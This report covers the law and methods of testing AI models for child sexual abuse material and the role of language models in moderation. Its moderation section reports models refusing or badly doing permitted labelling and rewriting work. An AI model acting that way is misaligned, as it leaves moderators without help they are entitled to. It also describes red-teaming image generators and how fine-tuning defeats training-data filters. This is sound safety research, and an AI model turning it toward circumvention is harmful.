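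Kale and colleagues warn that researchers may expose themselves to legal risk even by seeking out models that other people have trained on CSAM. Researchers usually test whether a model memorised particular training images by prompting it to reproduce them, which would break US law if the images were CSAM. Arkansas has protected some testing under state law, but a state exemption cannot prevent a federal prosecution. There are also proposals for a federal rule.

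### Developers' liability in Germany and the EU's planned revision

The American cases mostly concern people who make or hold images. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examined when German law might also punish the people behind a model. The team included public prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office, legal scholars and computer scientists. They applied existing law to invented scenarios in which a user deliberately generates realistic CSAM. They varied features such as the model's purpose, how its developer released it, whether its terms of use banned CSAM and how well it moderated content.

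Under German criminal law, only individuals, not companies, can be guilty of a crime. The main offender in the scenarios is generally the user. An independent developer, a researcher who publishes a model or a company's legal representative may also be liable for assisting. For a company's model, the legal representative would normally be responsible rather than the employees who built it.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that liability requires at least conditional intent, which in German law roughly means that a person recognises that a crime may result and accepts it. Carelessness alone is punishable only where a statute expressly makes it so. The developer's technical expertise, the moderation methods and any features that help users share generated pictures can all affect the assessment of intent. An expert who released a model without safeguards, knowing that people were likely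 to use it for CSAM, would find it harder to deny intent than a hobbyist who had never considered the possibility.

Good moderation may reduce developers' legal risk, but the most direct way to test it could itself be a crime. A tester who deliberately generated CSAM would be doing the same thing as the user in the scenarios. Section 184b of the German Criminal Code exempts some possession that serves only state tasks, agreements with a competent authority, or official or professional duties, but it is uncertain whether a company's own red teaming would qualify. A court could also disagree with the study's legal interpretation.

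German law in this area follows EU Directive 2011/93, which covers realistic images as well as photographs of real children. The directive requires countries to punish acts committed "without right", and its preamble lets them provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes. Countries can therefore exempt research in their own laws, but the directive does not guarantee a developer the same exemption throughout the EU.

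The European Commission proposed a revised directive in February 2024, partly to deal with AI-generated material. The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its negotiating position that December, and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2025. The Commission's proposal did not specifically permit developers to test generators.

### British law before 2026

Gullon-Scott (2026) explains in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that the constitutional right that protected Anderegg has no real counterpart in Britain. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 bans making and distributing indecent photographs of children. Since 1994 it has also covered pseudo-photographs, computer-made images that look like photographs. A realistic AI image could therefore be illegal without meeting the American test for obscenity.

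British law made some allowance for research, but mainly as a defence to possession. Under the Criminal Justice Act 1988, a person with a "legitimate reason" for having an image has a defence. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), the High Court accepted that academic research could be such a reason but told courts to be sceptical of people who claimed it. There was no equivalent defence for making an image, and courts treated even downloading a file as making it.

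A narrower defence covered people who had to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Before 2026 a developer could have argued that testing its model served this purpose, but it would have had to prove that generating the image was necessary. Prosecutors could easily have replied that lawful substitutes existed. In 2026 Britain added a defence for authorised testers.

### Abusive material that testers may hold

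Most other kinds of abusive content do not present this problem. Kale and colleagues describe CSAM as the only media that is illegal to create, possess or distribute in the United States. They note that medical records and classified documents are also restricted, but authorised people can work with them. They add that AI companies may lawfully write malware and train models on it, and that leading laboratories do.

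The table gives a rough comparison. National laws vary, and a file may break other laws, such as those on privacy or copyright.

| Material | May a tester hold it? | What the law mainly restricts |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM | Generally no | Creating, possessing and sharing it |
| Intimate images of adults without their consent | Often yes, subject to privacy law | Sharing them, and in some countries creating them |
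| Terrorist manuals | Generally yes in the US; in Britain only with a reasonable excuse | Possession in some countries, and sharing them to help terrorists |
| Hate speech and much extremist propaganda | In many countries, yes | Publishing it, in some countries |
| Sexual text about adults | In many countries, yes | Publishing obscene text, or giving it to children |

The American definition of child pornography covers only visual depictions, so it excludes sexual text about children. But Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that many legal systems and child-protection organisations also count text and audio as CSAM. A developer that tests a chatbot in several countries therefore cannot assume that written material is lawful in all of them.

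Intimate images of adults are an intermediate case because the harm comes from the lack of consent. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish such images without consent, including AI-generated ones, but not to possess them. It also exempts good-faith disclosure for a legitimate scientific purpose, an exception the federal CSAM statutes lack. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by making it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. A developer can still test whether a model will undress people by paying adult volunteers who agree to the use of their pictures. It cannot do the same with children, because a child cannot consent.

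In Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, such as a terrorist manual, without a reasonable excuse. Since 2019 the Act has expressly listed academic research and journalism as examples of reasonable excuses. This gives researchers a statutory defence, but it does not give every company permission to build an archive of bomb-making instructions.

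The law rarely stops a developer from building a test set of hate speech, harassment or most kinds of extremist propaganda. *SITO* could therefore use invented cases of bullying, and OpenAI could generate gore and extremist videos for its tests. Developers still face other obstacles, because real messages contain personal information, reviewers may find the material distressing, and people disagree about what counts as hateful. A model trained to refuse abusive requests may also refuse to write the test cases.

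## When a model's own safeguards hinder moderators

Moderation teams use general-purpose language models to label posts as abusive or harmless, and to write abusive examples for training smaller, cheaper detectors. The law usually lets them hold the text involved, such as hate speech, harassment and grooming messages. But a model trained to avoid abuse may refuse the work or do it badly, and its provider may suspend a team's account for repeated requests. More teams may soon rely on these models because Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, closes at the end of 2026, according to *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026).

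### Refusals and false alarms in labelling

In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, to classify 500 memes from a public collection of hateful and harmless ones. Of the 487 memes with usable results, the model refused 144, or 30%. The researchers then sent the picture from each refused meme without its text. The model refused 72 of these pictures and accepted the other 72, so they attributed half of the refusals to the picture and half to the text. One refused picture was a popular and harmless image of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing. The paper's accuracy figures are hard to use because a table that is supposed to leave out the refusals adds up to all 487 memes.

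How a team counts refusals can greatly change its results. Suppose a model receives 100 abusive posts, refuses to label 30 and correctly labels 63 of the other 70. Its recall is 90% on the posts it answered but 63% on all of them. If the team's software treats a refusal as "not abusive", 37 abusive posts get through.

Newer models vary in how often they refuse. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) tested nine models on posts that combine pictures and text, and found that most rarely refused but that GPT-5 refused too often. In Yue and Vance's study, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 1.25 million news comments with almost no missing answers. The larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled a sample of about 61,000, from which Yue and Vance dropped only 198 discussion threads, about 1.4%, because Sonnet had not given one of the permitted answers.

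The Claude models' main fault was flagging too much. Human raters called 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Haiku flagged 22%, so the raters could agree with at most about a third of its flags. Yue and Vance traced many of the false alarms to the word "you". Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Among comments that the raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more, compared with 6% and 10% for a single human rater. This bias could be a serious problem in private chats, where people address each other all the time.

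Moderators may also want a model to rewrite a hateful post in neutral language. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models on this task, using about 47,000 toxic English posts from three datasets. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the dataset. These rates include answers that rewrote the post but added moral advice. A person can delete the advice, but software that publishes the rewritten text automatically might include it.

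Refusals were more common for some targets than for others. Im and colleagues divided each group's share of the refusals by its share of the original posts. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, so if 10% of posts mentioned a nationality, about 16% of the refused posts did. It was 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex. Another language model identified both the refusals and the groups, so its mistakes affect these ratios. Still, a moderation team that relied on such a model would probably get less help with attacks on religious and national groups than with sexist ones.

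### Why providers are wary

Im and colleagues call these refusals false because the instruction was harmless, even though the text was not. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They gave nine models 1,357 harmful passages, none involving child sexual abuse, and nine ordinary tasks such as translating or summarising. On average, the translation task produced harmful output for 51% of the passages. The researchers count this as a safety failure and point out that a professional code of ethics requires human translators to refuse material that could harm the public.

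But a moderator who can't read the language a threat is written in needs an accurate translation of it. Chu and colleagues judged whether the output was harmful without considering why someone wanted it, so they would count that translation as a failure too. A model trained to refuse more of these passages would probably do better on their test and worse on the one by Im and colleagues.

The text of a request often does not show whether it is meant for moderation or abuse. A request for 50 insults aimed at a religious group could come from an engineer building a filter or from someone planning a harassment campaign who claims to be an engineer. The provider can look at the account's history, but a new moderation team may not have one.

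Providers also have good reason to be stricter about models writing abuse than about models labelling it. An abuser could immediately send a generated insult or grooming message, whereas a label is usually a single word. Labels still carry some risk, because an abuser could use them to learn which messages a filter catches.

Anthropic's usage policy focuses on how customers use its models and does not exclude any industry as such. If the company suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or limit or close the account. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025, of which about 1,700, or 3%, succeeded. The figures do not show how many of the users who appealed were moderators, or whether the failed appeals had merit.

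### What models produce when asked for abusive examples

In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a training set for hate speech detectors and measured how often models refused to write the texts and how mild the texts were. They sent the same 155,380 requests to each of eight models, asking for short texts about 34 identity groups. Half of the requests asked for positive views, so a model that did as asked would produce hate speech at most about half the time. A text counted as hateful if at least four of six AI systems judged it hateful. The table shows four of the models, and its last column is the product of the other two.

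| Model | Requests answered | Answers judged hateful | Hateful texts per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.3% | 4.3% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.1% | 3.9% | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.5% | 3.6% | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 18.7% | 186 |

GPT-4o mini answered most of the requests, but few of its answers were hateful. A team that checked only for refusals would think it had a large set of abusive examples when most of them were harmless. Claude 3 Haiku refused most of the writing requests but could still recognise hate speech. It was one of the six judges, and in a trial on 14,385 posts from a public dataset, it caught 96.6% of the hateful ones.

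Refusals can also skew training sets. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refused to write toxic text about marginalised groups more often than about dominant ones. A training set made from the models' output would therefore have fewer examples of attacks on marginalised groups. Zhang and colleagues dealt with uneven coverage by taking up to 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless texts for each group.

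Bullying is harder to imitate than a single hateful remark because it develops between several people. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer et al., 2026) compared 10 group chats in which teenagers had acted out bullying with 40 chats generated by each of three models. Three experts read 20-message excerpts without knowing their source. They found bullying in every excerpt from the teenagers, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3, but in only two thirds of those from GPT-4o.

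Grok-2 had the opposite problem, with profanity making up about 38% of its bullies' words, compared with 9% for the teenagers' bullies. Llama 3.3 roughly matched the teenagers' rate of profanity, but only 5.6% of its bullies' messages were humorous, compared with 13.3% for the teenagers. A detector trained on such chats might learn to detect swearing but miss mockery. The comparison is small, and because the teenagers were playing roles, their chats may also differ from real bullying.

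### How well detectors learn from synthetic abuse

Synthetic examples can still be useful for training. *Synthetic vs. Gold* (Kazemi, Kalaivendan et al., 2025) compared the accuracy of cyberbullying detectors trained on different data.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real messages with human labels | 81.5% |
| Real messages with AI labels | 79.1% |
| Synthetic messages | 75.8% |
| A fifth of the real messages, about 260 | 73.7% |

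Performance fell by 2.4 percentage points when model labels replaced the human ones, and by 5.7 when synthetic messages replaced the real ones as well. So a team with plenty of unlabelled real messages should probably have a model label those before generating synthetic ones. The last row suggests that a few hundred real messages can work nearly as well as a whole synthetic set.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, describes a similar result for AI labels. Three models labelled 48,330 media-bias examples by majority vote, and classifiers trained on those labels matched classifiers trained on human labels. However, the result concerns media bias rather than abuse, and Haiku's trouble with "you" shows how AI labels can pass on a systematic error.

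The hate speech results are more favourable to synthetic text. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 67,452 of their synthetic examples and tested it on four public datasets. Its average F1 score rose from 70.7% to 78.4%, and it beat Meta's moderation model of the same size on three of the four. This is good evidence that synthetic text can improve a general model, but it does not show that the text is as useful as the same amount of real hate speech.

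In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) found a clearer disadvantage to synthetic data, although they trained models to rewrite toxic text rather than detect it. A model trained on human-written toxic text scored 0.481 on a combined measure of neutrality, fluency and preserved meaning, while models trained on synthetic text scored between 0.322 and 0.459. The researchers attribute the gap to the synthetic text's repetitive vocabulary. One generator used a single swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

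Repetition is probably only part of the explanation. One synthetic set contained 386 different insults, almost as many as the 390 in the human data, but the model trained on it scored only 0.338. That set was made by adding insults to negative film reviews, which often changed the reviews' meaning. Counting different insults is therefore a poor way to check whether synthetic data is good enough.

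### Moderation models and written policies

A team that only needs labels can avoid most refusals by using a model built for moderation. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation service sort text into categories and do not hold a conversation, but they have other weaknesses. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 85.3% on one hate speech dataset and 55.5% on another. On the first dataset, it scored 92.8% for text about Christians and 63.5% for text about straight people. Llama Guard 3's categories may also differ from the platform's own rules.

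OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a classifier that takes a written policy and the text to judge, and returns a decision with its reasoning. Moderators can edit the policy and run the model again straight away. A conventional classifier is trained only on labelled examples, so changing a rule means retraining it.

OpenAI recommends this approach when a platform has too few examples to train a good classifier, or when the harm is changing quickly. Anyone can download the model and run it without an account. The larger version fits on a single high-end graphics processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. A platform can therefore keep users' private messages on its own machines. Both versions handle only text.

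On OpenAI's own test, the larger version scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, as Maginative reported in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. These scores look low partly because the test applied several policies to each text and gave credit only if the model got all of them right. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only about 47% of the time.

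OpenAI names two limitations of safety reasoning. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and reasoning about every message takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI addresses the second by using small, fast classifiers to select the content that needs a closer look. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of its launches.

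An open-weight classifier also creates a security risk, because abusers can download it and test messages in private, where no provider can notice the pattern or close the account. A platform can make this testing less useful by keeping its policy secret and combining the classifier's output with other signals, such as an account's age and whom it contacts. The platform still needs real examples of abuse to test the classifier, since a written policy replaces only the training examples.

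### Policy exceptions and verified access

A classifier cannot write abusive examples, so a team that needs them may need its model provider's permission. A September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* allowed the company to adjust its restrictions by contract for selected government customers. Its example was foreign intelligence analysis. A commercial platform's moderation team would not qualify under those terms.

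Verified access could give a provider the information about purpose that the text of a request lacks. The provider would check that an organisation moderates content, then allow named employees to do particular tasks, such as producing harassment examples in a fixed set of categories. It would log the requests and review unusual ones.

Even with permission, a model could still refuse, because refusals come partly from its training. The provider would also have to offer a version with fewer refusals, like the "helpful-only" model that OpenAI used to test Sora 2's filters. Such a version would be useful to abusers, so a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password could do more damage with it than with an ordinary account. The logs might also contain victims' private messages.

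Verification also favours large companies, which can supply contracts and security audits. A volunteer who moderates a small forum may have no such evidence. Outside researchers face a similar problem and can lose their accounts for testing a model's safeguards. Small teams can use open-weight classifiers for labelling instead, which is a strong reason to keep those classifiers available despite the security risks.

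### Building a grooming dataset from 200 real messages

Suppose a platform needs 5,000 labelled grooming-like messages to build a detector, but its moderators have confirmed only 200 real ones. Not all 5,000 have to be grooming. The detector must also learn from harmless messages that look similar, such as those from a coach arranging a lift or a cousin sending a present. The platform could aim for 2,500 of each, with invented numbers like these:

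| Source | Grooming | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that moderators have confirmed | 200 | 0 |
| Chats that users have reported | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Chats between offenders and adult decoys | 500 | 500 |
| Messages written for the dataset | 600 | 600 |

The platform should first set aside 100 of the 200 confirmed messages for the final test. It can use 50 of the others for training and 50 to choose a threshold. All messages from one offender should go into the same group, or recognising that person's style will raise the detector's test score. If the detector catches 90 of the 100 test messages, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 83% to 94%. The platform can use ordinary chats to measure false positives.

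The reported chats are the best source of further examples, because they are real and come from the platform's own users. Moderators can write a policy that describes grooming tactics such as flattery, gifts and pressure, and run an open-weight classifier over these chats in-house. Suppose it flags 2,600 messages and reviewers confirm 1,200. At two minutes per flagged message, the review takes about 87 hours. The other 1,400 are also useful, as examples of harmless messages that a classifier wrongly flagged. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the messages it did not flag, or the new detector will miss the same kinds of abuse.

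Chats with decoys, who are adults posing as children, are easier to obtain than victims' conversations. But *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) warns that real victims, police officers and decoys use different language, so models trained on decoy chats may generalise poorly. The platform should use decoy chats for training and keep them out of the final test.

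The 600 invented grooming messages are the riskiest material and may be the least useful. Before anyone writes them, the platform's lawyers should check that such text is legal in every country where staff will handle it, and any AI provider involved should agree in writing. The messages can leave out sexual content and focus on earlier grooming tactics. The same people or model should write both these messages and the 600 harmless ones, because otherwise the detector may learn to recognise the writer instead of the grooming.

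The platform can then train one detector with these 1,200 invented messages and one without, and run both on the 100 real test messages. Suppose the detector trained without them catches 84, and the other catches the same 84 plus four more. If the invented messages made no real difference, all four disagreements would still favor the same detector about one time in eight, so this result would be only weak evidence that they helped. New cases that moderators confirm should go into the test set first, because the platform has other sources of training text.

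## The case for testing with lawful substitutes

A platform can lawfully collect grooming messages from its own chats, but the developer of an image generator may not collect or create CSAM. The developer can still test the generator on lawful material that resembles CSAM in some respect. For instance, a tester might request an image of a child wearing glasses to learn how easily the model combines children with something that appeared mostly on adults in its training images. Supporters of such tests accept the legal bans and want safety methods to work within them.

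### Working within the bans

Kale and colleagues call the restrictions on CSAM "ethical and necessary" and think AI safety research has to adapt to them. Standard methods in the field rely on inspecting harmful training data, prompting a model for harmful output and comparing results on a public benchmark, so they ask for methods that need none of these. Their 15 open problems include how much partial cleaning of training data helps, how to stop a model from combining children with sexual content, and how to assess models automatically.

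Even if the law changed, there would still be reasons to test with lawful substitutes. Kale and colleagues point out that new images based on existing CSAM would harm the victims again, and that viewing them could traumatise testers. They also warn that any secure route for testing models on CSAM would need careful rules to prevent leaks and misuse. Using a picture of a child wearing glasses avoids nearly all of these problems. Another harm they describe is that circulating synthetic images make it harder for police to find real victims, but this matters less for testing because a laboratory could keep its images from circulating.

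Kale and colleagues do not think substitutes can answer every question, and they also want governments to let vetted institutions test models for CSAM under tight controls. They argue that law and technology have to advance together, in reply to critics who suggest that legal reform would make new techniques unnecessary. A university laboratory can start work on substitutes without waiting for a new law.

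The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, gives companies similar advice in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026). Where companies cannot lawfully test for illegal content, the group suggests testing lawful content and scenarios that come close to it. Child-safety and legal experts should help decide which risks need a substitute. The tests should also imitate real offenders as far as the law allows, for example by using several languages and spreading a request over several steps. The group concedes that legal limits restrict what such testing can reveal.

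A lawful test may still produce an illegal image by accident, so the Tech Coalition advises companies to set up reporting procedures before testing. It has written a template for reporting such images to NCMEC as the product of a test, so that police know there is no typical suspect or victim to look for.

The guide also warns against judging a model by its number of failures. Five hundred harmful outputs would be a failure rate of 50% in 1,000 attempts but only 0.005% in 10 million. A rise in failures may mean testers have become better at finding them. The advice is sound, although the coalition represents companies that have their own reasons to dislike raw failure counts.

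Outsiders can seldom check how a company tests. Kale and colleagues examined the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a model card or system card, and only the cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 discussed CSAM. Companies may run tests that they don't document publicly, and their public statements can be vague. Runway, which makes video generators, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it tests its models thoroughly "to the extent legally permissible", which could describe a long programme of substitute tests or a few quick checks.

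### Testing each half of a forbidden combination

The simplest substitute test checks separately whether a model can produce the lawful components of an illegal image. Thorn suggests that a model that can create images of children and images of nude adults can also create sexual images of children, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. A tester can therefore request ordinary pictures of children and, separately, adult nudity, without ever combining the two requests.

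This reasoning depends on composition, the ability of image models to combine things they learned separately. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on composition for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and MIT (NCII is non-consensual intimate imagery). One theoretical study found that a model's ability to combine two concepts is the product of its abilities to produce each one, so a model that has barely learned one of them will rarely combine them. It starts to combine them once it has learned both reliably. In benchmarks of real image generators, quality fell as the number of concepts in a request rose.

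If a model cannot produce adult nudity, a user is unlikely to get sexual images of children from it by prompting alone. If it can produce both adult nudity and ordinary images of children, the developer should assume that it can combine them unless something prevents it. But testing for each ability separately does not measure how often the model would combine them.

Nearly every general-purpose image model can draw children, so in practice the result depends only on whether the model allows adult nudity. Two models that allow it get the same result, even if one has strong safeguards against sexual images of children and the other has none. Testing abilities separately can also miss those that emerge when someone combines functions. Mai and colleagues cite research in which combining ordinary functions restored nudity that developers thought they had removed from a model.

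Written descriptions are another substitute for illegal images, according to the trade publication TechTarget, but they cannot show what an image generator will produce. To measure composition, researchers need a lawful combination to stand in for the illegal one.

### An experiment with children and glasses

The figures for detecting children in training data came from the first stage of a larger experiment, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. Cretu and colleagues wanted to test Thorn's recommendation to remove pictures of children from training data that also contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow Thorn's recommendations, but nobody had tested whether this one prevents a model from producing CSAM.

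The researchers chose a child wearing glasses as their target, with glasses standing in for sexually explicit conduct. They reasoned that glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers take that person for a child. They counted anyone under 18 as a child, whether in a photograph or in artwork, and included sunglasses and goggles as glasses.

They trained image models from scratch on two collections of captioned pictures. CC3M had about 2.3 million pictures of all kinds, and LAION-Face had about 34 million pictures with human faces. For each collection, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on those left after an automatic filter removed suspected pictures of children. They kept the rest of the training the same, so any difference between the two models would come from the filtering.

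To measure the effect, the researchers described misuse as a game in which a user sends the model a prompt and wins if the image shows the target. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − r)^n. They defined difficulty as the smallest n that brings this chance to at least 95%. If half of all attempts succeed, the difficulty is five.

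People recruited online used a seven-point scale from −3 to 3 to rate how confident they were that an image showed a child with glasses. The researchers counted any positive rating as a success. The raters also estimated the youngest person's age and judged whether the image looked like a photograph or art.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Share of child pictures the filter caught | 94% | 87% |
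| Child pictures left after filtering (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed with ordinary prompts | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts needed with prompts refined by software | 9 | 7 |
| Average apparent age without filtering | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age after filtering | 15.0 | 15.4 |

Filtering made the target harder to produce. After Cretu and colleagues adjusted for image style and quality, raters' confidence was 2.4 points lower for the filtered CC3M model than for the unfiltered one, and 2.1 points lower for LAION-Face. Even so, a user needed at most 12 attempts, which corresponds to a success rate of about 23% per image.

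The researchers suggest that a developer pick a long period, such as 20 years, and check whether a user would need at least that long to succeed. If each attempt took a minute, 12 attempts would take 12 minutes. For the same user to need 20 years, fewer than about one in 3.5 million attempts could succeed.

The people in the filtered models' images also looked seven or eight years older. This could matter because offenders differ in the ages they look for, and some American states punish images of younger children more severely. But a 15-year-old is still legally a child, so the change does not mean the defence worked.

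Filtering did much less against users who could alter the model. When the researchers trained the filtered models further on a small set of pictures of children, the CC3M model needed only one more attempt than the unfiltered one, and the LAION-Face model needed no more. The average apparent age fell to 11.3 and 9.9. The researchers also adapted models to draw particular child actors, and filtering made no significant difference. Five members of the team rated those images because they thought it unethical to send pictures of identifiable children to strangers. They later questioned their use of the actors' public photographs, so even a lawful substitute can raise problems of consent.

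A perfect filter might not have helped either. The researchers imitated one by testing an existing image model on Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. None of their prompts produced the character. After they trained the model further on pictures of Sprigatito, one researcher counted 87 images out of 100 that showed it wearing glasses. The name contains the Spanish word for kitten, which might have helped the model, so they repeated the test with the letters scrambled and got 85.

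The filter also affected harmless pictures. The filtered models drew mothers who looked older, and the one trained on LAION-Face had more trouble drawing a playground. Cretu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to a model that its developer controls and none to an open-weight model.

The researchers tested filtering alone, whereas a company would normally combine it with other safeguards. Their models were also much smaller than commercial ones. They expect the target to be easier to produce with more training data, because more pictures of children would get past the filter. LAION-Face required fewer attempts, which fits that prediction, but it also had more faces and a less effective filter, so size may not be the only reason.

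### A smaller experiment with hair colour

Some of the children left in the filtered collections may have worn glasses, so those models may have been trained on the combination that was supposed to be missing. Kale and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment by training image models on celebrity portraits in which nobody had both glasses and a chosen hair colour. Each training set contained 4,000 portraits of people with that hair colour but no glasses, and between 64 and 4,000 of people with glasses and a different hair colour.

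The models still produced the missing combination. When the chosen hair colour was blonde and the training set had 750 portraits of people in glasses, about 0.1% of the generated images showed a blonde person with glasses. With 1,000 such portraits, the share was 1.5%. In a test with black hair, the researchers generated images using a method meant to bring out the combination. It appeared in 9% of the images when the training set had 64 portraits of people in glasses, and in 27% when it had 250.

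Kale and colleagues take the sharp rise between 750 and 1,000 portraits as a sign that partial cleaning may work, though they think the standard it must meet is high. The two tests used different hair colours, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the results suggest that a model may rarely produce a combination by chance but often produce it for someone who is trying to get it. A developer who ran only the gentler test could easily mistake such a model for a safe one. Nobody yet knows how many examples a large commercial model would need.

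### Judging a model without producing an image

Companies that host other people's models have a harder problem. Their users share adaptors, small add-on files that specialise a large image model in a subject or style. Hosts want to find adaptors made to generate CSAM before anyone downloads them, but running one to see what it produces could create CSAM. There are also too many to check by hand, as Civitai users trained hundreds of thousands in a single month.

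Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, describe a method from MIT, Boston University and Thorn that examines what happens inside the model. Most image generators start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture emerges. At every step, the model's layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. Earlier research found that activations reflect what the picture will show. The method, called Gaussian probing after the type of noise, works as follows:

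1. Software attaches the adaptor to its base model.
2. It feeds the model random noise without a text prompt.
3. It runs the noise-removing steps and records the activations at a few chosen layers, but never turns the result into a picture.
4. It averages the activations over all the steps and many samples of noise, which gives one list of numbers for each adaptor.
5. A classifier trained on adaptors of known purpose uses this list to decide what the new adaptor is for.

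The adaptor's signature is a list of the activations, each averaged over all steps and noise samples. Averaging reduces the random variation between samples and leaves the adaptor's general effect on the model. If adaptors for sexual content all shift the activations in a similar direction, even a simple classifier can separate them from other adaptors.

The researchers first tried the method on lawful material. They trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures from seven collections and 1,000 on adult pornography from three. They searched the pornography for CSAM and removed what they found, but acknowledged that the remaining images might include adults who had not consented. They also varied the training settings at random so that the classifier could not rely on them to tell the two groups apart.

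Next they left whole collections out of the training to see whether the classifier would recognise sexual content from an unfamiliar source. Gaussian probing did well, but a simpler classifier that used the adaptors' raw weights did better for two of the three base models. The simpler classifier was probably relying on quirks of the collections, because further tests showed that the raw weights often revealed which collection an adaptor came from, even when both collections contained only ordinary pictures.

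On adaptors from Civitai, raw weights and Gaussian probing both had an AUC of 0.92. After the researchers removed one superficial trace of how the adaptors had been trained, the AUC fell to 0.83 for raw weights but was 0.94 for Gaussian probing.

For the final stage, organisations with legal authority gave the project access to adaptors specialised for CSAM. The researchers never possessed these adaptors or any CSAM. There were 18 adaptors for one base model, 34 for another and 74 for the third. The comparison group was about 1,000 adaptors from Civitai for ordinary and adult content.

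Gaussian probing identified every CSAM adaptor. It wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adaptors for two of the three base models and 4.2% for the third. It also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of adult adaptors. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that some of these were trained on CSAM, so the true error rate for adult adaptors is unknown.

Perfect recall on samples this small is still compatible with true miss rates of up to about 15%, 8% and 4%. A 1% false alarm rate across several hundred thousand adaptors would also produce several thousand false alarms a month. The researchers describe the result as evidence that these adaptors can be separated from others, and do not claim near-perfect detection in practice. Their method looks for adaptors trained directly on abusive material, so it may miss harmful abilities that arise when someone combines several files.

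The paper withholds the source of the CSAM adaptors for good security reasons, so readers cannot tell whether a few people with similar habits made most of them. If so, the classifier may have learned those habits. Thorn also has an interest in the result, because it may help platforms adopt the method and it offers red-team sessions to AI companies (Thorn, *Red Teaming for AI Companies*). An independent replication would be valuable.

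The method may still carry legal risk even without a finished picture, because the American rule on data that can be converted into an image could apply. Mai and colleagues note that official British guidance takes the same approach. By the last noise-removing step, an image generator normally holds a compressed version of a picture, even if nobody decodes it. A host without special authority would want legal advice before running suspicious adaptors this way.

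### Using age as a stand-in

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that analyses the adaptor file without running the model. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is the most common type of adaptor. An adaptor changes a layer of the model by adding a grid of numbers, ΔW, to its weights. In the simplest case, ΔW = γwaᵀ, where a is the cue that triggers the change, w is what the adaptor adds to the layer's output, and γ is the strength of the change. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, recovers the direction of w however strong the change is. The researchers trained a classifier on these directions from many layers.

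The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, trained adaptors on computer-generated faces of children, youths and adults, using age as a lawful stand-in for CSAM. It used no CSAM adaptors. The classifier separated the three groups with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. On a wider set of subjects that included birds, scenes and textures, Gaussian probing was slightly better, at 0.986 against 0.976.

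The researchers ran two further tests to examine how the age classifier would perform outside the laboratory. They applied it to 627 adaptors for unrelated subjects, and it did not confidently assign any of them to an age group. They also trained 270 adaptors on mixtures of adult and child faces. The classifier's score for "child" rose steadily with the share of child faces (rank correlation 0.94), although its training data included no mixtures.

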